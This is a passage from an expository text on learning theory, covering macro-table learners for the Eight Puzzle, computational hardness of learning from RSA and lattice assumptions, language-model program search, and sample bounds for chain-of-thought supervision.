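A direct calculation explains the result. The learned solver fails on a new problem only if the problem needs a macro that appeared in none of the 40 examples. Because the number of solvable positions equals the product of the column sizes, each position corresponds to a choice of one cell from each column. If all positions are equally likely, the cells within each column are also equally likely, and the columns are independent.

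Take a column with j possible values, one of which needs no macro. A new problem needs a particular non-trivial macro from this column with probability 1/j, and 40 examples all miss that macro with probability ((j − 1)/j)⁴⁰. There are j − 1 such macros, so the column adds

(j − 1) × (1/j) × ((j − 1)/j)⁴⁰ = ((j − 1)/j)⁴¹

to the chance of failure. For the blank, j is 9 and the contribution is 0.80 percent. Tile 1 adds 0.42 percent, tile 2 adds 0.18 and tile 3 adds 0.06, while tiles 4 to 6 together add about 0.01. The total is about 1.5 percent, close to the observed 1.3.

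The small difference could easily be due to chance. If a macro for the blank is missing, the solver fails on a ninth of all problems. Only about four such macros would be expected to be missing across 50 training sets, so one more or one fewer changes the average by about 0.2 percentage points.

The same reasoning explains why the learning curve started slowly, rose steeply and then levelled off. Tadepalli and Natarajan attribute the slow start to a solver needing the right macro for every subgoal and failing if even one is missing. If every column must contain the required macro, the expected accuracy is 0.3 percent after two examples, 34 percent after ten and 80 percent after twenty.

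The bound is so much larger mainly because it has to hold for every distribution. Suppose the problems were instead drawn uniformly from the 35 positions that each need exactly one non-trivial macro. The learner would then gain at most one macro from each example, and its expected error after 40 examples would be (34/35)⁴⁰, or 31 percent. About 100 examples would be enough to meet ε = δ = 0.1 in this case. The rest of the gap comes from overcounting in the general proof, since many of the incomplete tables lack the same macros.

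The teacher in the experiment was a search program that shared the learner's table. It reused the macros already there, searched for a new one only when it reached an empty cell, and gave that macro directly to the learner. The learner never had to split a solution into macros, so the experiment did not test serial parsing. This arrangement also guaranteed that a single table could produce all the solutions. The learning curve measures how quickly random problems fill a table.

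### Changing the goal or the order

A macro table works for one goal state. If every operator has an inverse, Korf's solver can still get from any state to any other. It solves both the starting state and the desired state, then follows the second solution backwards, which roughly doubles the number of moves. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020) reuses macros in a planner. It learns macros that change few features, such as one that exchanges three tiles of the Fifteen Puzzle and leaves the blank where it was. On 100 random new goals for the Fifteen Puzzle and Rubik's Cube, planning with the same macros took about as long as before and succeeded as often.

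The order of the features matters more, because the parser cannot find the cuts without it. Tadepalli and Natarajan argue that SOAR's success with macros in the Eight Puzzle also depended on a known order. Its designers gave SOAR nested subgoals: first the blank, then the blank and tile 1, then the blank and tiles 1 and 2. Tadepalli's earlier method, *batch parsing*, learns the order along with the table. It fills one column at a time and compares several examples to decide which feature the column belongs to. It works on the Eight Puzzle, but in some specially constructed domains it picks a wrong feature and has to backtrack. In 1996 Tadepalli and Natarajan knew of no method that provably learns both the order and the table from such examples.

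Some valid orders give much shorter solutions than others. When Korf deliberately chose an awkward order for the Eight Puzzle, the average solution length rose from 39.78 to 58.06 moves.

### Checking that a domain is decomposable

The theorem assumes serial decomposability, which a learner may have no practical way to check. A given order fails if two states agree on the first i features but some operator gives feature i a different value in each. Such a counterexample is quick to verify but may be hard to find among exponentially many states. Bylander (1992), in *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability*, proved that deciding whether an operator is *not* serially decomposable is NP-complete, with or without a given order, so a polynomial-time test for decomposability exists only if P = NP.

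Checking a whole problem is even harder, because the solvable states must also be closed under the operators. Bylander showed that this task is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The same paper proves that every solvable instance of a problem in this class can be converted into a serially decomposable problem. A serially decomposable problem therefore always has a macro table, but filling in the table may take a long time.

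These are worst-case results, and some domains are easier. For domains where every operator only rearranges the values of the features, Chalasani and colleagues found a randomized polynomial-time test for total decomposability. Their test for serial decomposability takes exponential time. If the operators are available as logical formulas, Tadepalli and Natarajan suggest drawing a graph of which features affect which others. If the graph has no cycles, a suitable order exists. If every operator has an inverse, there are no dead ends. A learner with black-box operators can use neither shortcut unless someone supplies this information.

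### Shortest solutions don't fit a table

A teacher that always gives a shortest solution is a poor choice for learning a macro table. Each macro in Korf's Eight Puzzle table is as short as possible for its cell, so no table with the same order of features can average fewer than 39.78 moves. But every position can be solved in at most 30 moves. A teacher that always gives shortest solutions therefore can't match any table with this order, and the theorem offers no guarantee. Tadepalli and Natarajan consider it highly unlikely that a table with any other order would match it either.

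A shortest solution need not pass through the table's subgoals. It may not bring the blank to the centre with tile 1 in its corner until the last few moves. The parser would then store nearly the whole solution in one cell, as a long macro that solves one problem. In a serially decomposable domain, that macro would still be valid for its cell, so the learned solver could solve new problems with it, but the solver's solutions would seldom match the teacher's.

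Ratner and Warmuth proved in the 1980s that finding a shortest solution to the N × N version of the puzzle is NP-hard, so no fast solver can always find one unless P = NP. *A simple proof that the (n² − 1)-puzzle is hard* (Demaine and Rudoy, 2017) gave a shorter argument for the same result. Finding a solution of any length is easy by comparison. If each of Korf's macros is as short as its cell allows, the solution they produce is never longer than the number of features times the largest distance of any state from the goal.

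## Finding a solver that fits the examples

The control-rule learner quickly constructed a solver that fits the examples by using most specific generalizations, and the macro-table learner did so by using serial parsing. Many hypothesis spaces have no such quick method. The sample bound guarantees that any solver consistent with the examples is good enough, but it doesn't help the learner find one. A space with a log-cardinality of only 100 bits contains about 10³⁰ solvers, far too many to test one by one.

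### Fast learning requires fast fitting

In *Some Results on Learning*, Natarajan made the connection between learning and fitting exact. Let a *fitting procedure* for F be a program that takes a set of examples and returns a member of F consistent with all of them, if there is one. The theorem has two halves:

- If F has polynomial log-cardinality and a polynomial-time fitting procedure, then F is learnable in polynomial time.
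- If a polynomial-time learner for F always outputs members of F, then F has polynomial log-cardinality and a randomized polynomial-time fitting procedure.

The theorem covers yes/no functions and functions that return strings, such as solution sequences of limited length. For the first half, the learner requests as many examples as the sample bound requires and runs the fitting procedure on them. The proof of the second half turns the learner itself into a fitting procedure. Let S be a set of s examples that some function f in F fits:

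1. Give every example in S the same probability, 1/s.
2. Run the learner with ε = δ = 1/(s + 1). Whenever it requests an example, give it a random member of S.
3. The learner is now in the same position as if f were the teacher. With probability at least 1 − 1/(s + 1), its output has an error of at most 1/(s + 1).
4. A wrong answer on even one member of S would be an error of at least 1/s, which is too large. The output therefore fits all of S.

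The learner's running time is polynomial in 1/ε = s + 1, so the whole procedure is fast. If an unlucky run produces a function that doesn't fit S, the procedure can detect this by checking the function against S, and try again.

The second half helps prove that learning is hard. For some families, deciding whether any member fits a given set of examples is NP-hard. A polynomial-time learner for such a family would solve NP-hard problems in randomized polynomial time, which would mean that RP = NP, an unlikely outcome.

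Hardness results of this sort always rest on an unproved assumption. Pitt and Valiant, in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, point out that if P = NP, most reasonable families would be learnable, because checking whether a hypothesis fits the examples is quick and finding one would then be quick too. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026.

### When the form of the output is the obstacle

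Finding a single conjunction that fits the examples is easy, but finding two conjunctions joined by *or* that fit them is hard. Pitt and Valiant prove that the second task is hard by reducing a colouring problem to it. Given some items and some groups of those items, the problem is to decide whether each item can be coloured red or blue so that no group is all one colour. This problem is NP-complete.

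The reduction from the puzzle to a fitting problem gives each item a feature. Each item supplies a yes-example that lacks only that item's feature, and each group supplies a no-example that lacks the features of all its members. With four items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}, the yes-examples are 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and the no-examples are 0011 and 1000.

One valid colouring makes items 1 and 3 red and items 2 and 4 blue. It corresponds to the rule

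(x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₄),

with one conjunction for each colour. The yes-example for a red item has every blue feature, so it satisfies the blue conjunction, and the reverse holds for a blue item. Each group contains both colours, so its no-example lacks a feature from each conjunction and satisfies neither.

Conversely, any rule of this form that fits the examples gives a valid colouring. If a conjunction requires a feature to be absent, it can be dropped or replaced and the rule will still fit, so we can assume that both conjunctions require only the presence of features. We colour each item according to a conjunction that its yes-example satisfies, which can't require that item's feature. If all members of a group had the same colour, that colour's conjunction would require none of their features. The group's no-example would then satisfy it, so the rule would not fit. A polynomial-time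 learner that outputs two conjunctions would therefore solve the colouring puzzle, so no such learner exists unless RP = NP.

If the teacher's rule joins four conjunctions, the learner still can't succeed even when allowed to use five. Finding a partial rule can be just as hard. Pitt and Valiant show that even when some single conjunction covers half of the yes-examples and none of the no-examples, no polynomial-time learner can reliably find one that does about as well, again unless RP = NP.

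A larger change of form does remove the difficulty. The rule above is equivalent to

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₃ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄),

a list of clauses that must all hold, each with at most two conditions. Any two conjunctions joined by *or* can be rewritten this way. To fit such a list, the learner starts with every possible clause and deletes those that a yes-example violates, as the learner in the lion example did with attributes. Like conjunctions, these lists are closed under intersection. They therefore meet the conditions on select-sets in Tadepalli and Natarajan's second theorem, and a learner can use them for control rules that the original form would make too hard to fit.

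The price is a larger hypothesis space. With 20 features there are 800 clauses of one or two conditions, so the log-cardinality can be as high as 800 bits, compared with about 63 for two conjunctions. For ε = δ = 0.05, the sample bounds are:

| Form of the output | 20 features | 40 features | Polynomial-time fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| two conjunctions joined by *or* | 939 | 1,818 | impossible unless RP = NP |
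| clauses of at most two conditions | 11,151 | 44,422 | yes |

For k conjunctions, Kearns's *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning* puts the gap between the number of examples the known fast method needs and the lower bound at a factor of about nᵏ⁻¹. Because the lower bound ignores computing time, this gap doesn't prove that every fast learner needs the extra examples.

In other cases the richer form needs few extra examples. The rules mentioned earlier that require at least k of a chosen set of features are hard to learn in their own form. But if the learner may give the features any real-valued weights, it can fit the examples in polynomial time by linear programming, and the number of examples it needs grows only roughly in proportion to n.

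### When no form of output helps

If the learner may output any polynomial-time program, any hardness must come from the prediction task itself. The evidence for such hardness comes from cryptography. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. Kearns explains that if one exists, work by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali implies that no polynomial-time learner can learn all circuits of some polynomial size. By the earlier estimate, 25,000 examples still provide enough information to learn a circuit of 100 gates, but that estimate does not bound the computing time.

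Kearns and Valiant extended this limit to much simpler functions. One of their constructions uses the RSA cryptosystem. A user picks two large primes p and q, publishes their product N and an exponent e, and keeps a second exponent d secret. Anyone can encrypt a number x by computing xᵉ modulo N, which is the remainder when xᵉ is divided by N. The user recovers x by raising the result to the power d, again modulo N.

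With p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55, and one valid pair is e = 3 and d = 27. The number 7 encrypts to 13, because 7³ = 343 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55. To decrypt, the owner computes 13²⁷ modulo 55 and gets 7.

The learning task is to predict the last binary digit of x from the encrypted number. An eavesdropper can make any number of examples by choosing values of x and encrypting them. If a learner could turn these examples into a good predictor, the eavesdropper could use it on other people's messages. Alexi and colleagues had shown how to recover all of x from a predictor that is only slightly better than guessing.

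To simplify the target, each example also includes the results of repeatedly squaring the encrypted number. For 13 these are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31 modulo 55. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, decryption only has to multiply 31, 36, 4 and 13. A Boolean formula of polynomial size can do this, so formulas are hard to learn if RSA is secure. The same holds for finite automata and for shallow threshold circuits, a simplified kind of neural network.

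Kearns shows that the result even covers formulas in which each variable appears only once. Pitt and Valiant had already proved that it is hard to find a formula of this kind that fits the examples. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no richer form removes this difficulty, whereas one does for pairs of conjunctions.

Computing time is the learner's only limitation. For primes of 1,024 bits, p, q and e together take 4,096 bits, so about 57,000 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. With unlimited time, the learner would need only one example, because every example includes N, which the learner could factor to find p and q.

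The same idea gives a problem domain in which solved examples don't help the learner. The starting state contains an encrypted number, two operators write the digits 0 and 1, and the goal test encrypts the written number and checks whether the result matches the number in the starting state. A solver that contains the decryption exponent d is fast. The learner can produce solved examples itself by encrypting random numbers, so if it could learn a fast solver from a teacher's examples, it could also break RSA without a teacher. In the hidden-formula domain, though, a single example was enough.

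### The cryptographic assumptions in late 2026

Kearns and Valiant also based constructions on two other problems, recognising squares modulo N and factoring products of certain primes. A learner for formulas would solve all three, so the limit holds as long as any one of them is hard. But a polynomial-time factoring algorithm would make all three easy. Such an algorithm exists for quantum computers, but by 5 December 2026 no one had published one for ordinary computers.

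Factoring records don't amount to such an algorithm. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit number, found in September with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors, and the computation took about 30 processor-years. By the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the best published method for numbers of this size, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work. The sieve's running time grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial.

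Later announcements cast more doubt on the assumptions. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the affected systems or describe the methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA is affected. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

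There was also a rumour of polynomial-time factoring on ordinary computers. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) traced it to unnamed sources and found no published method as of 28 November. A weakness in RSA could be serious without allowing a polynomial-time attack, so the disclosures don't settle whether factoring is hard in the sense the learning results require.

If factoring were easy, the constructions based on it would no longer show that formulas are hard to learn. The limit for circuits would still hold if any other one-way function exists. Kearns also proves a general version, in which the decryption functions of any suitable encryption system are hard to learn. Such systems can be built from lattice problems, which concern regular grids of points in many dimensions and underlie several newer encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial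 Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. If P = NP, none of these assumptions would hold.

### Searching among short programs

A natural hypothesis space is the set of all short programs in some language. With an alphabet of 128 symbols, each symbol takes seven bits, so the set of 100-symbol programs has a log-cardinality of at most 700 bits. About 10,000 examples are then enough for ε = δ = 0.05. The simplest fitting procedure tries all programs in order of length, with a time limit on each run because some never halt. But there are about 10²¹ strings of just ten symbols, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 37,000 years.

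Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, let a language model propose the candidates instead. Their method, LLM-PV, works as follows:

1. It splits 200 labelled examples into 100 for training and 100 for validation.
2. It shows the language model the training examples and asks for up to five Python programs.
3. It runs each program and discards duplicates and programs that fail to give an answer.
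4. It returns the program with the fewest errors on the validation examples, which the model never sees.

They tested it on 13 yes/no tasks. In one, the answer depends on whether an odd number of ten hidden positions contain a 1. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 new inputs of length 100 for some of the tasks. With the tools, GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025, could write and run code before it proposed a program. The last column gives the best result from three small language models whose parameters were adjusted on the same 200 examples.

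| Task | LLM-PV, GPT-5-Thinking with tools | LLM-PV, GPT-5-Thinking without tools | Small models trained on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| parity of ten hidden positions | 100% | 50.4% | 50.7% |
| balanced brackets of two kinds | 100% | 79.9% | 52.7% |
| is the number prime? | 100% | 52.9% | 58.9% |
| is the number plus 47 prime? | 80.6% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| parity based on the SHA-256 hash function | 50.1% | 50.2% | 51.2% |

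With tools, LLM-PV scored 100 percent on ten of the 13 tasks. The small models are a weak comparison because they are far less capable than GPT-5-Thinking. A better comparison is GPT-5-Thinking asked to label new inputs directly instead of writing a program. With the same tools, it reached 79 percent on the ten-position parity and 62 percent on primes, so asking for a program helped. However, the figure of five candidates understates the search, because the model could test many ideas on the training examples before proposing a candidate.

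Programs can also work for inputs longer than those in the examples. After training on inputs of length ten, LLM-PV often found rules that still worked at length 100. On five ordinary data tables, it did about as well as standard methods but was best on only one.

A classical procedure can fit parity without a language model. Each example gives one linear equation about which positions count, and a program can solve the equations in polynomial time. With 100 positions, 200 random examples almost always leave a single solution. The tasks on primes and brackets are harder to fit by a general method, but they have familiar answers that were probably in a language model's training data.

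Singhal and colleagues also prove that a simplified form of gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, needs a number of examples at least proportional to √N/2ᵇ to learn a hidden parity, where N is the number of possible sets of hidden positions and b is the number of bits in each gradient value. For ten positions out of 100, √N is about 4.2 million, so the bound is useless when b is 32. The evidence at this size comes from an experiment in which a network with 75 million parameters fitted 100,000 examples perfectly but scored 50.7 percent on new ones.

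#### What the validation examples guarantee

The finite-class bound applies to the candidates that the model proposes, however it found them. Once the model has written five programs, they form a hypothesis space of size five, and the validation examples are a fresh sample. If the chosen program makes no mistakes on 100 of them, then with 95 percent confidence its error is at most

(ln 5 + ln 20)/100 ≈ 4.6 percent.

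As with any test on new problems, the length of the program doesn't matter. A bound based on length would be useless here, because it would exceed 100 percent for a 100-symbol program even with all 200 examples.

This calculation does not ensure that any of the five programs will be good, meaning that its error is at most ε. Singhal and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on p, the probability that a single proposal is good. With k independent proposals, the chance that none is good is (1 − p)ᵏ. Their theorem requires this chance to be at most δ/2, so for five proposals and δ = 0.05, p must be at least 52 percent. Random strings of symbols would almost never be good programs, so the method depends on the model making good programs much more likely. The theorem assumes a value for p, and only the experiments show that p was high enough on particular tasks.

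The two prime tasks suggest that p depends on more than program length. Adding 47 to the input lengthens the program by only a few symbols, yet accuracy fell from 100 to 80.6 percent. SHA-256 is a public function that a short program can call, but its outputs look random, and no model did better than chance.

Better language models may raise p for many useful programs, but they can't avoid the cryptographic limits. A polynomial-time model, combined with a program that checks polynomially many of its proposals, is a polynomial-time learner. If RSA is secure, such a learner will almost never propose a working decryption program from the public key and examples alone, even though a short one exists.

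## Seeing only answers or seeing every step

In the RSA example, the learner sees the decryption program's answers but not its steps. A teacher who knows the secret exponent could also write out the steps. For the encrypted number 13, the repeated squares modulo 55 are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31, and the running product is 13, 52, 52, 2, 7. The product doesn't change at the third square, so the program used only the other four. These are 13 to the powers 1, 2, 8 and 16, so the exponent is 1 + 2 + 8 + 16 = 27, and a learner who sees this one chain of steps can decrypt every other message. This doesn't threaten RSA, because an eavesdropper who doesn't know the exponent can't write such chains.

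### One rule applied T times

Joshi and colleagues compare the two kinds of training example in a simple model of text generation. A *next-token rule* f takes a text (any finite string of tokens) and returns one token. The generator starts with a prompt, applies f to the text so far, appends the resulting token, and repeats until it has added T tokens. These T tokens are the chain, and the last one is the answer.

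For example, let the tokens be 0 and 1, and let f return 1 if the last two tokens differ and 0 if they are the same. With the prompt 01 and T = 4, the text grows as follows:

01 → 011 → 0110 → 01101 → 011011

The chain is 1011 and the answer is 1. The training example is the prompt 01 with the answer 1 under end-to-end supervision, or the same prompt with the chain 1011 under chain-of-thought supervision. In both cases, the learned program must predict the answers to new prompts, with ε and δ as before. The teacher's rule belongs to a known space F.

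The model matches the older setting closely:

| Problem solving | Text generation |
|---|---|
| state | the text so far |
| operator | append a particular token |
| control knowledge | next-token rule |
| solution sequence | chain |
| goal test | stop after T tokens |

Tadepalli and Natarajan's learner always sees the solution sequence, so their definition corresponds to chain-of-thought supervision. The match is weakest in the last row, because counting to T, unlike a goal test, does not show whether the answer is right.

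If F is finite, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on T. Each rule in F determines one map from prompts to answers and one from prompts to chains, so iterating the rules creates no new candidates. The earlier bound for consistent solvers, (1/ε)(ln |F| + ln(1/δ)), therefore applies unchanged with either kind of supervision. For example, if each rule compares a weighted sum of the last 20 tokens with a threshold, F contains at most 2⁴⁰⁰ rules, so 5,605 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05 with chains of any length.

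This depends on using the same rule at every step. If each step can have its own rule, there are |F|ᵀ candidates, so the log-cardinality is T times as large. For T = 100, the bound rises to about 555,000 examples. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies this version. Its learner treats each step as a separate learning problem and allows each an error of ε/T and a failure probability of δ/T, which comes to about 570,000 examples here. Joshi and colleagues point out that for threshold rules with separate weights at each step, the number of examples must grow in proportion to T.

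### How length matters when the learner sees only answers

For infinite spaces, the VC dimension d has to replace counting, and T comes back into the bound. Suppose the tokens are 0 and 1, and that the answers after T steps shatter m prompts. A rule's answer depends on what it returns for the prompt and for each text it passes through on the way. Different rules pass through different texts, and there are up to 2ᵀ − 1 possibilities for each prompt. All 2ᵐ combinations of answers must therefore come from the behaviour of F on fewer than m2ᵀ texts. By the inequality behind the shattering lemma, F can behave in at most (m2ᵀ)ᵈ ways on these texts, so

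m ≤ d(T + log₂ m).

For d = 1 and T = 100, the answers can shatter at most 106 prompts. In general, the number of examples grows at most in proportion to T.

Some spaces do grow this fast. In a construction from *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, each rule has an infinite string of bits, a. If the text so far is the beginning of a, the rule returns the next bit of a, and otherwise it returns 0. This space has VC dimension 1. If neither of two texts is the beginning of the other, no rule returns 1 on both. If one is the beginning of the other, every rule that returns 1 on the longer text returns the same bit on the shorter one, namely the bit that comes next in the longer text.

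Suppose a begins with T zeros and each prompt is a string of 1 to T zeros. From a prompt of j zeros, the rule copies out bits j + 1 to j + T of a, so the answer is bit j + T. The answers to the T prompts are therefore bits T + 1 to 2T, which can take any combination of values. If the prompts are equally likely, a learner that sees only answers needs more than T/2 examples to achieve ε < 1/4 and δ < 1/2, because it can only guess the bits it has not seen.

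Chains make the task much easier. The chain from a prompt of j zeros shows every bit up to j + T, which includes the answers to all the shorter prompts. A learner then errs only on prompts longer than any it has seen, so 60 chains are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. With answers alone, it would need more than 500,000 examples when T = 1,000,000. But the 60 chains then contain 60 million tokens, so whether they take less work to collect depends on how much work it takes to write out each step.

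The finite-class bound still holds for this space. A set of rules that differ in T free bits has a log-cardinality of at least T, so counting the rules would also give a bound that grows with T.

#### Rates between constant and linear

The same paper obtains slower growth by limiting where a may contain a 1. Suppose 1s may appear only at positions that follow the pattern 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, where each number is a square plus one, and the pattern may start anywhere in a. Any 100 consecutive positions include at most ten from this pattern, so the answers after 100 steps shatter at most ten prompts. In general, the VC dimension of the answers grows like √T under this restriction.

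Nearly every other rate is possible too. For any whole-number rate r(T) that never decreases and satisfies r(T₁ + T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂), some space of next-token rules with VC dimension 1 has answers whose VC dimension is between r(T) and 2r(T) for every T. So if we know only that the next-token rules have VC dimension 1, we can say almost nothing about how many answers a learner needs for long chains.

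The *Littlestone dimension* L is the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary chooses. Joshi and colleagues proved that with answers only, the VC dimension grows at most like L log T. In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) constructed spaces where it does grow this fast, so the logarithm can't be removed in general.

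A finite L is sufficient for slow growth but not necessary. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* gives a weaker condition for logarithmic growth, based on how much the possible chains from a single prompt can branch. It also proves that no dimension can both identify exactly the spaces that grow more slowly than T and bound their growth. Suppose such a dimension existed, with a bound M(k, T) for spaces of dimension k. We could then choose a slower-than-linear rate that exceeds M(1, T) at some length, M(2, T) at a greater length, and so on for every k. Some space grows at that rate, so it would have some finite dimension k, but its growth would exceed M(k, T) at one of those lengths.

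### Removing length from the bound for chains

With chains, the learner knows which texts the teacher's rule was applied to. A rule reproduces m chains exactly when it returns the right token on each of the mT texts in them. The counting argument therefore involves only mT texts instead of m2ᵀ, and the relevant dimension is at most the largest m for which 2ᵐ ≤ (mT + 1)ᵈ. For d = 1, this limit is 9 instead of 106 when T = 100, and 17 instead of 10,013 when T = 10,000. Joshi and colleagues used this argument to reach a bound proportional to d log T for any learner that outputs a rule consistent with all the chains.

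They left open whether even the logarithm was necessary. Four papers from 2026 removed it, each with a different learner.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* uses compression. Its learner finds a few training chains from which it can reconstruct all the others. It does this by fitting rules to small groups of these chains and taking a majority vote. As with short descriptions, a predictor that depends on only a few examples is unlikely to fit the rest by luck. The bound contains the *dual VC dimension* d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of rules and inputs exchanged. For many natural spaces d* is close to d, but it can be as large as 2ᵈ⁺¹, which is 2,048 for d = 10.

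Doron-Arad and colleagues start from a learner that predicts one token at a time and makes at most L mistakes. The learner writes a whole chain and, if it is wrong, sees the correction for only the first wrong token. All earlier tokens match the teacher's text, so the error is an ordinary next-token mistake. The learner can therefore write at most L wrong chains, however long they are. A standard conversion turns this limit into a bound for random examples. However, L can be infinite for hypothesis spaces that are easy to learn from random examples, such as thresholds on the real line.

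Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, achieved the best possible rate with a learner that uses a *one-inclusion graph*. Given a new prompt, the learner lists every combination of chains that rules in F can produce on the training prompts and the new prompt. It links combinations into groups that differ only in the chain for one particular prompt. For each group, it decides in advance which combination to guess if that chain were missing, balancing these choices so that no combination is passed over in too many of its groups. The combinations that agree with all the training chains form one such group, and the learner outputs the new prompt's chain from the combination it chose for that group. The graph is usually enormous, and the learner has to rebuild it for every new prompt.

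The best rate for single tokens depends on the DS dimension, but the chains can have a larger DS dimension than the next-token rules. Li constructs a space where it rises from 2 to at least 3. Li's proof therefore uses a stricter measure, the *parity dimension*, which is never larger than the DS dimension, and iterating the rules doesn't increase it. The result also covers chains that end with a stop token, so T doesn't have to be fixed.

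*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* reaches the same rate for binary tokens with a much simpler learner. *Bagging* means drawing several random samples with replacement from the training set, fitting a rule to each, and combining the rules' predictions by vote.

| Source | Learner | Chains needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | any rule that fits all the chains | (d log T log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε |
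| *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* | compression and majority vote | (d d* log(d d*) log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Doron-Arad and colleagues | converted online learner | (L + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Li | one-inclusion graph | (DS dimension + log(1/δ))/ε |
| *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* | bagging | (graph dimension + log(1/δ))/ε |

The *graph dimension* is the VC dimension of the rules' errors, where each token counts only as right or wrong. For binary tokens, the graph dimension and the DS dimension both equal d. The last two bounds then match the best possible bound for T = 1, so in the worst case learning to write a long chain takes no more examples than learning to write a single token.

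### Why a vote can beat a single consistent rule

The bagging paper cites a theorem by Li that some learners need the log T factor even though they fit every training chain. A small example shows how this can happen.

Each prompt is a list of T numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. The teacher's rule writes 0 at every step. F also contains T bad rules. Bad rule i behaves like the teacher's except at step i, where it writes a 1 if the i-th number is 1. Once a chain contains a 1, every rule in F keeps writing 1s, so one mistake makes the final answer wrong. Each bad rule therefore fails on 5 percent of prompts. The VC dimension is only 1, because no two bad rules make their mistakes at the same step.

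A bad rule still fits after m examples if none of the m prompts had a 1 in its position, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. With T = 1, it takes 59 examples to bring this below 5 percent. With T = 1,000, there are a thousand bad rules, and about six still fit on average after 100 examples, so a learner that picks an arbitrary consistent rule may pick a bad one. It takes 193 examples to bring the chance that any bad rule still fits below 5 percent, and 328 when T is a million. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to log T.

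Bagging avoids this because different random samples leave different surviving rules. Every rule in the vote may be bad, but the bad rules make their mistakes at different steps, so at any one step nearly all of them usually write 0. There is a vote at every step, and all the rules continue from the winning token, so one rule's mistake doesn't affect the others.

The general proof uses the same idea. For each prompt, there is a step at which a rule fitted to a random sample is most likely to be wrong. Considering only that step turns the chain into a single next-token example, so a bound that doesn't depend on T applies even to the worst step. Therefore, for most prompts, most of these rules are right at any given step, although possibly no single rule is right at every step.

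The vote needs about log₂(2T/δ) rules, which is 16 for T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 and 26 for a million steps. Running that many large language models for every token would take a lot of computation. The paper therefore shows how to replace the ensemble with a single rule, fitted to chains that the ensemble writes for new prompts. With 10,000 training chains of 1,000 steps, this takes about 160,000 extra prompts, but nobody has to write solutions for them. The ensemble's chains may not match any rule in F exactly, so this step needs a procedure that finds the rule in F that fits them best, which can be much harder than finding a perfect fit when one exists.

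These results describe how the number of examples grows, but the constants in the proofs are too large for practical use. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the proof for bagging requires more than ten million chains, though bagging may need far fewer. Inequalities from the same paper give a bound for any consistent rule of about 14,100 chains when T = 1,000 and 19,900 when T = 1,000,000. The bagging bound does not depend on T, but it would be smaller only for chains of more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps.

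A single rule can also avoid the logarithm if the learner chooses it well. For threshold rules on the last d tokens, the learner can choose the rule that separates the 0s from the 1s with the widest margin. At most d + 1 of the single-step examples determine this rule, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. These examples come from at most d + 1 chains. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* uses this to prove a bound proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε for any T. Chains help less when an adversary picks the prompts. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that the best learner for threshold rules then makes a number of mistakes proportional to d², with or without chains.

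### What the steps save in computing time

Learning from full chains instead of final answers can reduce computing time much more than it reduces the number of examples needed. A chain of T steps splits into T single-step examples, each with a text and its next token, so any fast procedure for fitting a next-token rule to single steps also fits whole chains. For threshold rules, linear programming does this in polynomial time.

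A learner that sees only answers has to find weights whose effect it can see only after T rounds of feeding the output back in. Joshi and colleagues prove that if certain constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, no polynomial-time learner can do this for threshold rules, whatever form its hypothesis takes. They show that a single threshold rule, applied repeatedly, can imitate any such circuit. For a circuit with 20 inputs, depth 2 and size 10, the rule looks at up to 6,048 tokens and runs for up to 3,024 steps. Evidence that these circuits are hard to learn comes from RSA and factoring, lattice problems, and the apparent difficulty of proving that random formulas have no solution, so a weakness in RSA would not be enough to remove it.

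#### Learning any short program

The number of examples needed can depend on a program's length and not on its running time. Joshi and colleagues show this with Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a long tape. For each internal state and each symbol the machine reads, a table gives the next state, the symbol to write, and the direction to move. In their construction, each token records one step of the machine, so the chain is a complete log of the computation.

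A machine with S states and three symbols has 3S table entries, so there are at most (6S)³ˢ possible tables. For S = 10, that is about 2 × 10⁵³ tables, and 2,517 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, even if the machine runs for a million steps.

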